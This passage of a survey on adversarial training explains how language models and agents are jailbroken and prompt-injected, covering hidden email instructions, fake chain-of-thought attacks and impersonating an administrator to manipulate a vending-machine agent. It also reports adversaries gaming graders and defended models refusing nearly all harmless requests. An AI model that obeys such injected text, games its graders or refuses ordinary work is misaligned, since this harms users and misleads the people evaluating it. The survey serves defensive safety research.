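Simplifying the formula can reverse the adversary's choice between several small disturbances and one large one. Koren and colleagues replaced log p with −log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. Four disturbances of 1, one per step, then have a total penalty of 4 × log 2, or about 2.8. One disturbance of 4 has a penalty of log 5, or about 1.6, so the adversary would choose the single large disturbance.

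The published tests contain several errors of this kind, and the papers point out most of them. In the ACAS X simulator, pilots received no early alerts about nearby traffic. Real pilots do receive them, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than the simulator implied. One near collision began from positions that the aircraft might never have reached in flight. Koren's simulated pedestrians moved without regard to the car, though real pedestrians usually try not to walk into it. In the flight-management study, an expert set the typical distances and directions between waypoints, but 5,000 runs with routes from a real navigation database produced no failures.

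Wrong probabilities can make AST report the wrong failure as the most likely, but the disturbances it found still cause a crash if the simulator's physics and its model of the target are right. Engineers can recalculate the failure's probability under a better model without running the search again. They can do this only for failures they have saved, and a search that keeps one best run may have discarded the failure that is most likely under the better model. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a generative model that instead learns to produce many kinds of failure in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The model covered about 80% of the failures found in ordinary random simulations, and mostly missed very rare ones.

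Anything the simulator holds fixed is a more serious problem, because the adversary can't vary it. The ACAS X tests assumed perfect sensors and obedient pilots, so they could not have found a failure caused by a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignored the advice. Faulty physics can also hide real failures, and it can create false ones. A more detailed simulator reduces these errors but leaves time for fewer runs. In the ferry study, one run took about a second in the detailed simulator and 2.2 milliseconds in the simple one.

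Test results can correct some errors during testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) first uses a stand-in for the target to learn to predict failures. It then tests the real target and adjusts the predictions to reduce the gap between the predicted and actual chance of failure from each starting situation. These adjustments correct errors about the target, but if all the tests run in one simulator, they can't correct that simulator's errors about the road.

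Engineers can avoid probabilities when only a few conditions matter. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) maps the boundary between the conditions in which a learned controller succeeds and those in which it fails. Where two tested settings give different results, the method tests settings between them until it locates the boundary. The researchers could check the method against all 1,152 combinations of conditions in their simulator, and they also ran the manoeuvres on a real test vehicle. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so a complete check would be impossible for an encounter in which two pilots can change course every second.

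## Training language models to attack and defend

Researchers who train one language model to attack another usually have a third model, the grader, score the exchange, because conversation has no simple test for failure. In Go, the rules determine the winner, and in a flight simulator, a few lines of code can check whether two aircraft came too close. But whether an answer about explosives is a failure depends on the purpose of the question and how much detail the answer gave.

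The moves are different too, because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10¹⁷⁴ possible messages of 37 tokens, more than the number of decision points in Go. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* that a standard game-solving algorithm would have to go through the whole vocabulary at every token. In most methods, therefore, the adversary writes a complete message without searching and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring messages more likely.

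If the target model's only goal is to avoid giving harmful answers, it can do so perfectly by refusing every request, whereas a Go player can't win by declining to play. A milder form is over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) attributes over-refusal largely to superficial cues such as safety-related keywords. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a Linux computer.

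Over-refusal can be extreme. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* tested an earlier defence, latent adversarial training, on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The defence nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it also reduced the share of harmless test prompts the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

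A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The user usually writes it, and might present a forbidden request as fiction or spread it over several innocent-looking questions.

A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to make it follow instructions that its developer or user did not intend. In an indirect injection, the text is in material that the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their inbox, and one of the emails might contain an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The model has to ignore that instruction and finish the summary, because refusing the whole task would be a poor defence that leaves the user without the summary they need.

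### From one adversary to populations

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed target, as Gleave's team had done with simulated robots. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The adversary started as another copy of Gopher, and the grader was a much smaller model that recognised offensive text.

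Before any training, the adversary generated half a million opening questions, and 3.7% of the chatbot's replies were offensive. The researchers then trained the adversary to imitate the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and continued with reinforcement learning. The most successful version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. This was another case of mode collapse, in which the adversary repeated questions about one imaginary situation that worked.

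Penalizing the adversary for drifting from its original word probabilities limited the collapse. The 40% figure came from a run with a penalty weight of 0.3. At a weight of 0.4, the adversary's questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human testers.

Ma and colleagues blame this kind of collapse on the fixed target, which never repairs the weakness that the adversary has found. They give an example in which 55% of an adversary's questions were about stealing and another 23% about killing. Their alternative, the Red Teaming Game, builds up a population of adversaries and a population of targets, somewhat like AlphaStar's league:

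1. Start with one adversary and one target.
2. Train a new adversary to do as well as possible against a mixture of the existing targets, with a bonus for attacks that differ in meaning from those of earlier adversaries.
3. Train a new target against a mixture of the adversaries in the same way.
4. Play every adversary against every target and put the average scores in a table.
5. Calculate how often each side should use each of its models so that neither could gain by changing its own mixture. Return to step 2 with these mixtures.

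In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. A computer can easily find an equilibrium among a dozen models, but finding one among all possible messages is infeasible. Ma and colleagues prove that their procedure approaches an equilibrium of the full game, but the proof assumes that each new model is close to a best response. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee this, so the final targets could still lose to a kind of attack that no adversary has learned.

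### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets*, has a single model play both sides. A round goes as follows:

1. The program draws a seed prompt from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Half of the seeds are harmful requests and half are harmless requests that resemble them.
2. In the adversary's role, the model rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request, or makes a harmless one look suspicious without changing what it asks for.
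3. In the target's role, the same model replies.
4. A grader called WildGuard judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. Training adjusts the model's single set of weights with the rewards from both roles.

Half of the seeds skip step 2 and go to the target unchanged, so the target also practises on plain requests. In each role, the model writes out its reasoning before its message, and the other role sees only the message. Otherwise, the target would know from the adversary's reasoning which prompts were disguised.

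Let a be the reward for avoiding a harmful reply and b the reward for refusing only when the prompt is harmful. The main cases are:

| Prompt | Target's reply | Target's reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | a + b | −a − b |
| Harmful | Harmless answer, no refusal | a − b | −a + b |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −a − b | a + b |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | a + b | −a − b |
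| Harmless | Refusal | a − b | −a + b |

If every prompt were harmful, a target that refused everything would always earn a + b, the maximum. When half of the prompts are harmless, the same target earns a + b on the harmful prompts and a − b on the harmless ones, for an average of a. A target that tells the two kinds apart earns a + b every time. The adversary also earns a reward when the grader puts its rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed, which keeps the mix of prompts balanced.

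Like AlphaZero, Self-RedTeam trains against an opponent that improves, but it has no tree search to imitate. It learns only from the scores its own messages receive, and the grader that assigns them can be wrong. A few methods do use trees. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, DialTree, as learning multi-turn jailbreaks by training on trees of dialogue.

### The equilibrium argument

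Self-RedTeam's developers prove that the target is safe if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium. The proof uses a simplified zero-sum game in which the target scores −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a refusal and at least 0 for any other safe reply. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt x draws a harmful reply.
2. An adversary that always sent x would hold the target to an average of −1, the lowest possible score.
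3. The equilibrium adversary must do at least as well, so the target's average at equilibrium is also −1.
4. The target could raise its average to at least 0 by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by changing its strategy, which can't happen at an equilibrium.

So no such prompt exists. The developers acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. A reply also counts as safe whenever the grader scores it as safe. A target that refuses everything would also satisfy the theorem.

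The real game has extra rewards, which the developers treat as constraints on the two roles. One constraint is that the target must not refuse harmless prompts. The developers argue that the theorem still applies, but step 4 relies on a target that refuses everything, which this constraint forbids. The step could instead use a target that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers all others. That assumes the target can always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is what training is supposed to teach it.

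### What Self-RedTeam achieved

The developers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, in runs of about two to four hours on four GPUs. The largest was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. This model gave harmful replies to 74.2% of the disguised harmful prompts in a WildJailbreak test before training and 37.2% afterwards. It still answered 96.9% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious, down from 99.2%.

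Training the same model on a fixed set of attacks reduced the attack success rate only from 74.2% to 50.5%, so the learning opponent seems to have helped. It didn't help on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell a model to play an unrestricted character, where about 10% of attacks succeeded after either method.

These results are for self-play combined with some ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Self-play alone produced a safer model, with 27.2% of the disguised prompts succeeding, but it lowered the model's win rate against a reference model in a test of general helpfulness from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the fine-tuning, the win rate was 38.1%.

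The private reasoning mattered most for Llama. Without it, the trained Llama answered only 52.8% of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious, compared with 93.6% for the full method.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An adversary trained against a fixed target used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, according to GPT-4o's classification. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

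Each training game lasts one exchange, and the trained models were less well protected against multi-turn attacks. PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a single prompt, succeeded on 21.8% of harmful requests against the 14-billion-parameter model before training and 10.8% after. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%.

### Separate models and different payoffs

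In Go, both players have the same job, so it makes sense for one network to play both sides, but attacking and defending a language model are different jobs. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a target. If the attacker and defender share weights, safety training may also make the attacker refuse to write attacks. Llama refused, so the researchers used a version with its refusals removed as the adversary.

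Their method, AdvGame, first appeared in December 2025 and trains two separate models in a game that is not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, they point out, the adversary could win by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a good way to turn down a harmful request. In AdvGame, the target should comply with harmless seeds and respond to harmful ones by steering towards safe, related information. The adversary's goal is to get the opposite response in each case, so gibberish is a poor result for both models.

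AdvGame's grader compares replies instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at choosing between two replies than at giving consistent scores. For each seed, the adversary writes two prompts and the target writes two replies to each. The grader picks the better reply to each prompt by the target's standard, then picks the better prompt by the adversary's standard. It never picks a prompt that changes the seed's meaning over one that preserves it.

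Training then makes each winner more likely relative to the loser. If π is the model's current probability for a reply, π₀ its probability before training, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, the target's loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss shrinks when the preferred reply gains probability faster than the rejected one. This technique is called direct preference optimization (DPO). The adversary's loss has the same form, with prompts in place of replies. Both models generate text using a running average of their recent weights, which makes training steadier.

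Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 target, and removed parts of their own method one at a time. The table gives the share of attack prompts that drew a harmful reply. The prompts are prewritten jailbreaks from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
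| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with single scores and GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO version, adversary doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO version, replies scored one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO version, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam. It has separate weights and swapped goals, but it trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each message and compares it with others written for the same prompt. The separate weights and swapped goals helped a lot on WildJailbreak but only a little on HarmBench and DAN. Most of AdvGame's advantage on those last two came from the way it grades and trains. No comparison changes only the payoffs, so these results can't show how much the zero-sum reward hurt Self-RedTeam.

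The fifth row casts some doubt on the idea that a language model needs an improving opponent. In that run the adversary learned to write prompts in the right format but got no reward for better attacks. The target still became almost as safe on HarmBench, although twice as many WildJailbreak attacks succeeded. Scoring replies one at a time hurt the results more, and generating text without the averaged weights hurt them the most.

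AdvGame's runs could also use much more computation, up to 768 processor-hours (48 hours on 16 graphics processors), compared with 8 to 16 for a typical Self-RedTeam run. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues used the weights that Self-RedTeam's developers had released, so some of the difference may come from longer training.

Self-RedTeam's result on DAN also depends on who measured it. Its developers report a drop from 39.0% to 22.2% for this Qwen model, while Paulus and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the grader, found no change. AdvGame isn't better on every test. With Llama as the target, 42.0% of DAN attacks still worked, compared with 32.3% for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's separate models and different payoff also did not remove the refusal problem, as its Llama answered only 69.9% of harmless prompts that looked suspicious, down from 98.8%.

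### The GRPO study

Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable. In June 2026, researchers at Microsoft reported in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that they could make it work. GRPO generates several messages from the same starting point and turns each score r into an advantage:

A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes messages with a positive advantage more likely. If four attacks score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four score 0, their advantages are all 0 and the model learns nothing. The target likewise learns very little from a weak adversary, because nearly all its replies are safe and earn about the same reward.

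The Microsoft team therefore trained the adversary alone before co-training began. The two models then took turns learning, each for ten steps while the other was frozen. The target's reward was 1 minus the adversary's score for the reply on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones, so refusing everything would have lowered its reward. The researchers also had to stop the models from exploiting the grader. For example, the target got no reward if it answered an English request mostly in a non-Latin script.

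Training the Qwen target against a 7-billion-parameter adversary cut the success rate of attacks from 18.8% to 8.1% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 31.7% on WildJailbreak. Training against a 14-billion-parameter adversary cut the rates further, to 4.7% and 21.2%. But the target also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that look suspicious. It answered 99.2% of them before training, 95.6% after training against the smaller adversary, and 88.8% after training against the larger one.

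These figures are hard to compare with AdvGame's because the study takes AdvGame's results from the earlier paper, and the two papers report quite different scores for the untrained Qwen model. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, the untrained model answered 95.6% in the study and 82.4% in the earlier paper. After training, the GRPO target answered 95.6% and AdvGame's answered 81.2%, so the gap between them mostly reflects the different starting scores.

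The GRPO adversary also settled on a narrow set of ways to frame its requests, so training against a target that keeps learning is not enough to prevent mode collapse. Two techniques for varying the adversary's wording did not solve this, probably because it can do so without changing its strategy. The researchers suspect that narrow training explains why 24% of DAN attacks still worked against their best target.

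The trained adversaries can test other models too. The best one, which could send up to five messages, drew harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 91% of HarmBench's requests. Its success rate was 82% to 89% on three models it had never trained against. A Llama model with its refusals removed but no training in attack succeeded on only 14% of requests against GPT-4.1, so removing refusals isn't enough to make a model an effective adversary.

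### Targets that use tools

Methods from autumn 2026 apply co-training to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. A program can sometimes replace the grader, because it can check whether the agent obeyed an injected instruction, such as one to send a file. CoER, which Zhang and colleagues published in September, does this by checking the record of the agent's actions or the final state of its tools. The target earns 1 for completing the user's task safely, −0.2 for failing the task without obeying the injection, and −1 for obeying it, even if it also completes the task. Doing nothing therefore scores better than obeying the injection but much worse than completing the task safely.

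The adversary controls only certain passages in the tool outputs, and it can adjust later injections based on how the target responded to earlier ones. Both models also train against saved older versions of each other, as AlphaStar's main agents did.

Zhang and colleagues tested each stage on 1,187 cases with an adversary whose weights stayed fixed:

| Target | Cases in which the injection succeeded | Cases completed safely |
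|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed injections | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-trained, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-trained, with older opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Then fine-tuned on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Co-training did somewhat better than training on fixed injections, but the final step made by far the largest difference. In that step, the saved adversaries attacked two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the target learned to imitate the runs in which those models had completed the task safely. Co-training contributed the adversaries and a better starting point. The 0.2% measures the target's resistance to this particular adversary, and a new adversary might do better.

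*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary write the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool outputs. It trains two separate models with zero-sum rewards, which shows that separate models don't require the swapped goals used in AdvGame. The target gets +1 or −1 for whether it acts safely, and another +1 or −1 for whether it completes the legitimate part of the task. The adversary's reward is the negative of the target's average reward over several attempts.

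The adversary's reward is highest when the target fails a task on every attempt, but the target learns nothing from such a task because GRPO uses only differences between attempts. *AgentSafeEvo* therefore gives more weight in training to tasks on which the target's results vary.

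## GPT-Red and the testing of OpenAI's models

Most of the co-training studies above used fairly small language models. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had applied the idea to its most capable models. It trained an adversary called GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then its best model, mainly to find prompt injections. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, and the *GPT-Red* paper describes it as the largest documented training run devoted to safety.

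OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training its next model, GPT-5.6, and then to measure how well GPT-5.6 resisted attacks. Weaker versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the *GPT-Red* announcement.

### What GPT-Red can see and change

OpenAI's threat model defines what the adversary may see, change and query. Under this model, GPT-Red controls either one tool output or a small set of files in each task. If a user asks an agent to research something on the web, GPT-Red can replace one search result. If the agent is making slides from the user's files, GPT-Red can add or alter a few minor files, such as downloaded market reports. It can't change anything with special authority, such as the file of standing instructions that a user writes for a coding agent.

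GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to change. It can try drafts on the target a limited number of times. After a trial, it sometimes sees everything the target did, and often the probability the target assigned to each token. OpenAI calls this black-box access because GPT-Red never sees the target's weights, but many real attackers would have much less access. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn which agents read them, and usually can't test drafts on those agents first.

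GPT-Red runs its trials with two tools. It writes a draft to a file in an ordinary computer terminal, then passes the file to a second tool, which inserts the draft into the task, runs the target and returns the result with feedback from grader models. GPT-Red can then edit the file and try again, or write code that runs many trials at once. In one example, it tested five wordings five times each and submitted one that had worked every time. This is a kind of search, but GPT-Red chooses each new draft by reading the earlier results rather than by using a fixed formula like AlphaZero's.

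OpenAI measured how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier attempts. It gave a model it had not trained as an adversary the same number of queries under two conditions. In the first, the model made each attack independently. In the second, it used the tool and could revise its attack after each result. The model succeeded on a larger share of tasks when it could revise, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

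### The training loop

Each round of training has seven steps:

1. The program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several target models.
2. It picks the place where GPT-Red may write, usually a tool output, and a goal, such as making the target delete a directory or send a password to an outside server.
3. GPT-Red tests drafts on the target and submits a final attack. The program discards the target's responses to the drafts.
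4. The program checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. It inserts the attack and lets the target continue the task from that point.
6. It checks whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the target completed the user's task, and rewards the two models accordingly.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the fourth step, GPT-Red could win in ways that no real attacker could. An attacker may control part of a web page, for example, but not the format in which the agent's search tool returns its results. Ordinary code does some of the checks, such as whether an attack fits the tool's normal format or stays within a length limit, and language models do the rest.

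Unlike the adversary in adaptive stress testing, GPT-Red is not penalized for valid but improbable attacks. That makes sense when simulating a deliberate attacker, who will use whatever works, but it also means that GPT-Red's success rates don't indicate how often such attacks occur.

Jailbreak tasks have two further checks. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate or reformat it, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

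An adversary can also exploit the grading. In one task, the developer's instructions banned certain symbols, and the adversary asked for an answer in Chinese, which the grading code counted as a violation. OpenAI says its adversaries commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. These cases are faults in the test, and a target trained to avoid them might learn to refuse reasonable requests. OpenAI later revised these tasks, and its system card for GPT-5.6 (the document that reports the model's safety tests), as amended in August 2026, describes grading that is less ambiguous and harder to exploit.

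### Turning ordinary tasks into tests

Collections of attacks from people or earlier models are limited in size, and a target can learn to resist the patterns in them while staying vulnerable to other attacks. OpenAI needed far more scenarios, so it converted tasks that it already used to teach its models to browse, write code and use other tools. Each converted task pauses the target partway through and lets GPT-Red edit something the target is about to read, such as a web page, an email, a calendar entry, a file in a code repository or the output of almost any function that a developer has connected. OpenAI can also convert any new kind of task that it adds to its ordinary training.

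Direct injections need a different setup, because the attack comes from the user. The developer might tell the model never to reveal a PIN, and GPT-Red writes the user's message. A few lines of code can check whether the PIN appears in the reply, so most of these tasks don't depend on another model's judgement.

Some tasks require the attack to be an image, so GPT-Red uses an image generator to make, for example, a realistic receipt with a false web address. If the image replaces one that the user's task depends on, it has to preserve the facts the target needs. Otherwise the target would fail the task whether or not it followed the injection.

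For jailbreaks, a grader scores how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise this score, and the target tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe answer. Partial successes therefore earn some credit, as near misses do in aircraft simulations.

### Frozen adversaries, earlier checkpoints and many targets

OpenAI tested its training method in smaller experiments, mostly on direct injections. In one, it trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of adversary. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the second was a frozen model that could also test drafts on the target, and the third learned alongside the target. The target that faced the learning adversary improved fastest and became the most resistant to attacks outside its training set.

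AdvGame's results left some doubt about whether the adversary needs to improve. OpenAI's experiment suggests that it does, at least for direct injections, where a weak adversary may soon run out of attacks the target can learn from.

During co-training, the adversary's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist one type of attack, then recovered as the adversary found another. The adversary began with attacks that claimed to override earlier instructions. It later found what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, which imitate the reasoning that many language models write out before they act, so the target treats the attacker's text as its own conclusions. Another research team independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

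To see whether the adversary lost the ability to beat earlier targets, OpenAI tested saved versions of it (checkpoints) against earlier and later checkpoints of the target. Later adversaries were almost always better against every version of the target, unlike Wang's Go adversary, which lost its early skill against the oldest KataGo network.

OpenAI also tried training only the adversary, with the target fixed. The paper reports, without figures, that these adversaries did better than co-trained ones against the target they had trained on, but did worse against other targets and were more likely to settle on one kind of attack. A developer who wants an adversary for several future models therefore has reason to prefer co-training. An adversary trained against a single finished model would give a tester a better lower bound on how exploitable that model is.

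In OpenAI's early experiments, adversaries co-trained against a single target often suffered mode collapse, settling on a narrow class of attacks. Adding more targets helped, especially targets with different strengths, because no single attack worked on all of them. To demonstrate this, OpenAI trained an adversary against nine frozen targets, then took the attacks that had succeeded against each target and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, so the adversary had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses. Because the targets were frozen, this suggests that a variety of opponents can help even when they don't improve.

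### Human testers, a vending machine and a coding agent

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals. Each attacker had to hide an instruction in material that the target, a GPT-5.1 agent, would read. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%.

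GPT-Red could try its drafts on the target and revise them. Neither the paper nor the announcement states how many tries the people had, or how much of the target's responses they could see. In the same test, GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an adversary, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could use the query tool. Some of the gap between 84% and 13% may therefore come from GPT-Red's access to the target.

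The training clearly helped as well, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of queries. OpenAI adds that the result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not. The competition used fixed scenarios, which gave people little chance to do so.

A second test targeted a live agent called Vendy, which Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and a closely matching simulation in which it could send messages and watch the agent's tool calls. GPT-Red then used the attacks it had developed there on the real agent. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100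 and offer that for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

The vending-machine test shows that an attack found in simulation can work on a running system. But a customer without the simulation would have had to experiment on Vendy itself, where its owners might notice. OpenAI reports no other attacker's results against Vendy, so it is hard to know how much of GPT-Red's skill the attack required. Impersonating an administrator is an old trick, and a person might have thought of it. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and in July new safeguards were being tested.

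The third test shows more clearly what the training added. GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without that training each tried to make a coding agent leak private data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. The agent ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker made three independent runs, in which it could work through the scenarios in any order and use what it learned in one on later ones. Both progressed at about the same rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

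GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and had the same access in this test, so its training is the most likely reason for the difference. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only ten scenarios and three runs. The target was a small model, and the advantage might be larger or smaller against a stronger one.

### Why GPT-5.6's scores differ so much

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI had it write prompt injections and included them in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 learned from these attacks much as Tseng's Go programs retrained against a frozen adversary. It was not one of the targets that learned alongside GPT-Red.

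OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways. Where OpenAI specifies which model it tested, the results below are for Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. Scores that OpenAI gives as the share of attacks resisted appear here as the share that succeeded.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks | 0.05% |
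| Indirect injections in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, which could revise its attacks | 3.77% |
| Fake chain-of-thought | Saved attacks from an adversary specialized in them | 4.1% |
| Search and function calls | An older collection of known attacks | 9.0% |
| Held-out attacks and tasks | GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition | Saved attacks written by people | 0% |

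The figure for indirect injections comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which also reports that the two smaller models did slightly better than Sol, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. On the older search and function-call test, Luna did slightly worse than Sol. A model's rank can therefore depend on the test, although chance might explain such small differences.

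The failure rates on the held-out sets are high partly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks. It measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Testing only with attacks already known to work well produces more failures than counting every attempt. For other held-out tests, OpenAI excluded from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in which the model works as a coding agent.

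GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks on its best held-out set, but only slightly more than half on its worst. OpenAI presents these results as a sign that training on weaker attacks also protects against stronger ones. Some of the attacks counted as successful may have been graded wrongly, because OpenAI acknowledges that ambiguous tasks and wrong labels sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

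OpenAI calculates the two lowest success rates for GPT-Red's attacks by dividing successful attacks by all queries to the target, including unsuccessful drafts. If GPT-Red needed 25 queries to find a working attack in every scenario, its success rate would be 4%, even though it eventually succeeded in all of them. So the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 can't be compared directly with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios. OpenAI's chart of success per query shows a steady fall from one model to the next, but comparing 84% with 3.77% would exaggerate that fall.

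Direct injections may be easier to resist because the user is openly asking for something the developer has banned. In an indirect injection, the target has to use the information in a web page or an email while ignoring any instructions in it. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference between 0.05% and 3.77%, and the two tests also use different tasks and graders.

TechRepublic points out that these figures don't measure the chance that an attack will succeed against a real user. The tests leave out the safeguards that OpenAI places around its models, which makes the success rates higher than they would be in use. But real attackers can choose their targets and may think of methods that the tests don't cover.

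The improvement since GPT-5.1 is large. Fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against that model. But the two models differ in general ability and in the rest of their training, and OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The smaller controlled experiments are therefore better evidence that GPT-Red caused the improvement.

OpenAI reports in its announcement that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the gains did not come from over-refusal, but it gives no figures for either claim.

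### Training and testing with the same adversary

GPT-Red generated attacks for training GPT-5.6 and most of the attacks used to test it. If GPT-Red never generates a certain type of attack, GPT-5.6 isn't trained against it and the tests don't reveal the weakness. Holding out some of GPT-Red's attacks from training doesn't solve this, because they still come from the same adversary. Holding out whole areas, such as coding, is a better check on whether resistance carries over to new tasks, but not to new types of attack.

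Go programs that had learned to beat one adversary often lost to its successor. GPT-Red's tests are more demanding than replaying old attacks, because it can revise its drafts in response to what GPT-5.6 does. But it learned its general methods of attack by training against older models. The closest equivalent to the Go experiments would be to freeze GPT-5.6 and continue training GPT-Red against it, and the paper reports no such test. OpenAI expects to train stronger adversaries against its newer models.

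Attacks written by people help with part of this problem because they don't follow GPT-Red's patterns. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition when OpenAI replayed them. The grader recorded one success, but inspection showed that this was a grading error.

That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the people wrote their attacks before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adjust them when it resisted. They had also succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which left little room for a newer model to improve. A stronger test would let skilled people attack GPT-5.6 directly for as long as they wanted, with the same query tool that GPT-Red had.

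Old attack collections also quickly stop being informative. In OpenAI's test of injections through connected services such as email, GPT-5.1 scored 65%, GPT-5.2 scored 97%, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. Once several models have a perfect score, the test can't distinguish a model that barely resists these attacks from one that would resist much stronger ones. An adversary that adapts to each new model remains informative for longer, provided its own training keeps up with the models it attacks.

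### Where GPT-Red had less training

OpenAI says GPT-Red had less training on attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks meant to elicit forbidden content. The attacks GPT-Red wrote for GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections.

GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to prompt injections improved a lot, but it performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in a separate test of jailbreaks over several turns. OpenAI calls the jailbreak test directional because it was still changing the method. Even so, the result suggests that a model can become more robust to one kind of attack without becoming more robust to another. Self-RedTeam's protection was similarly uneven.

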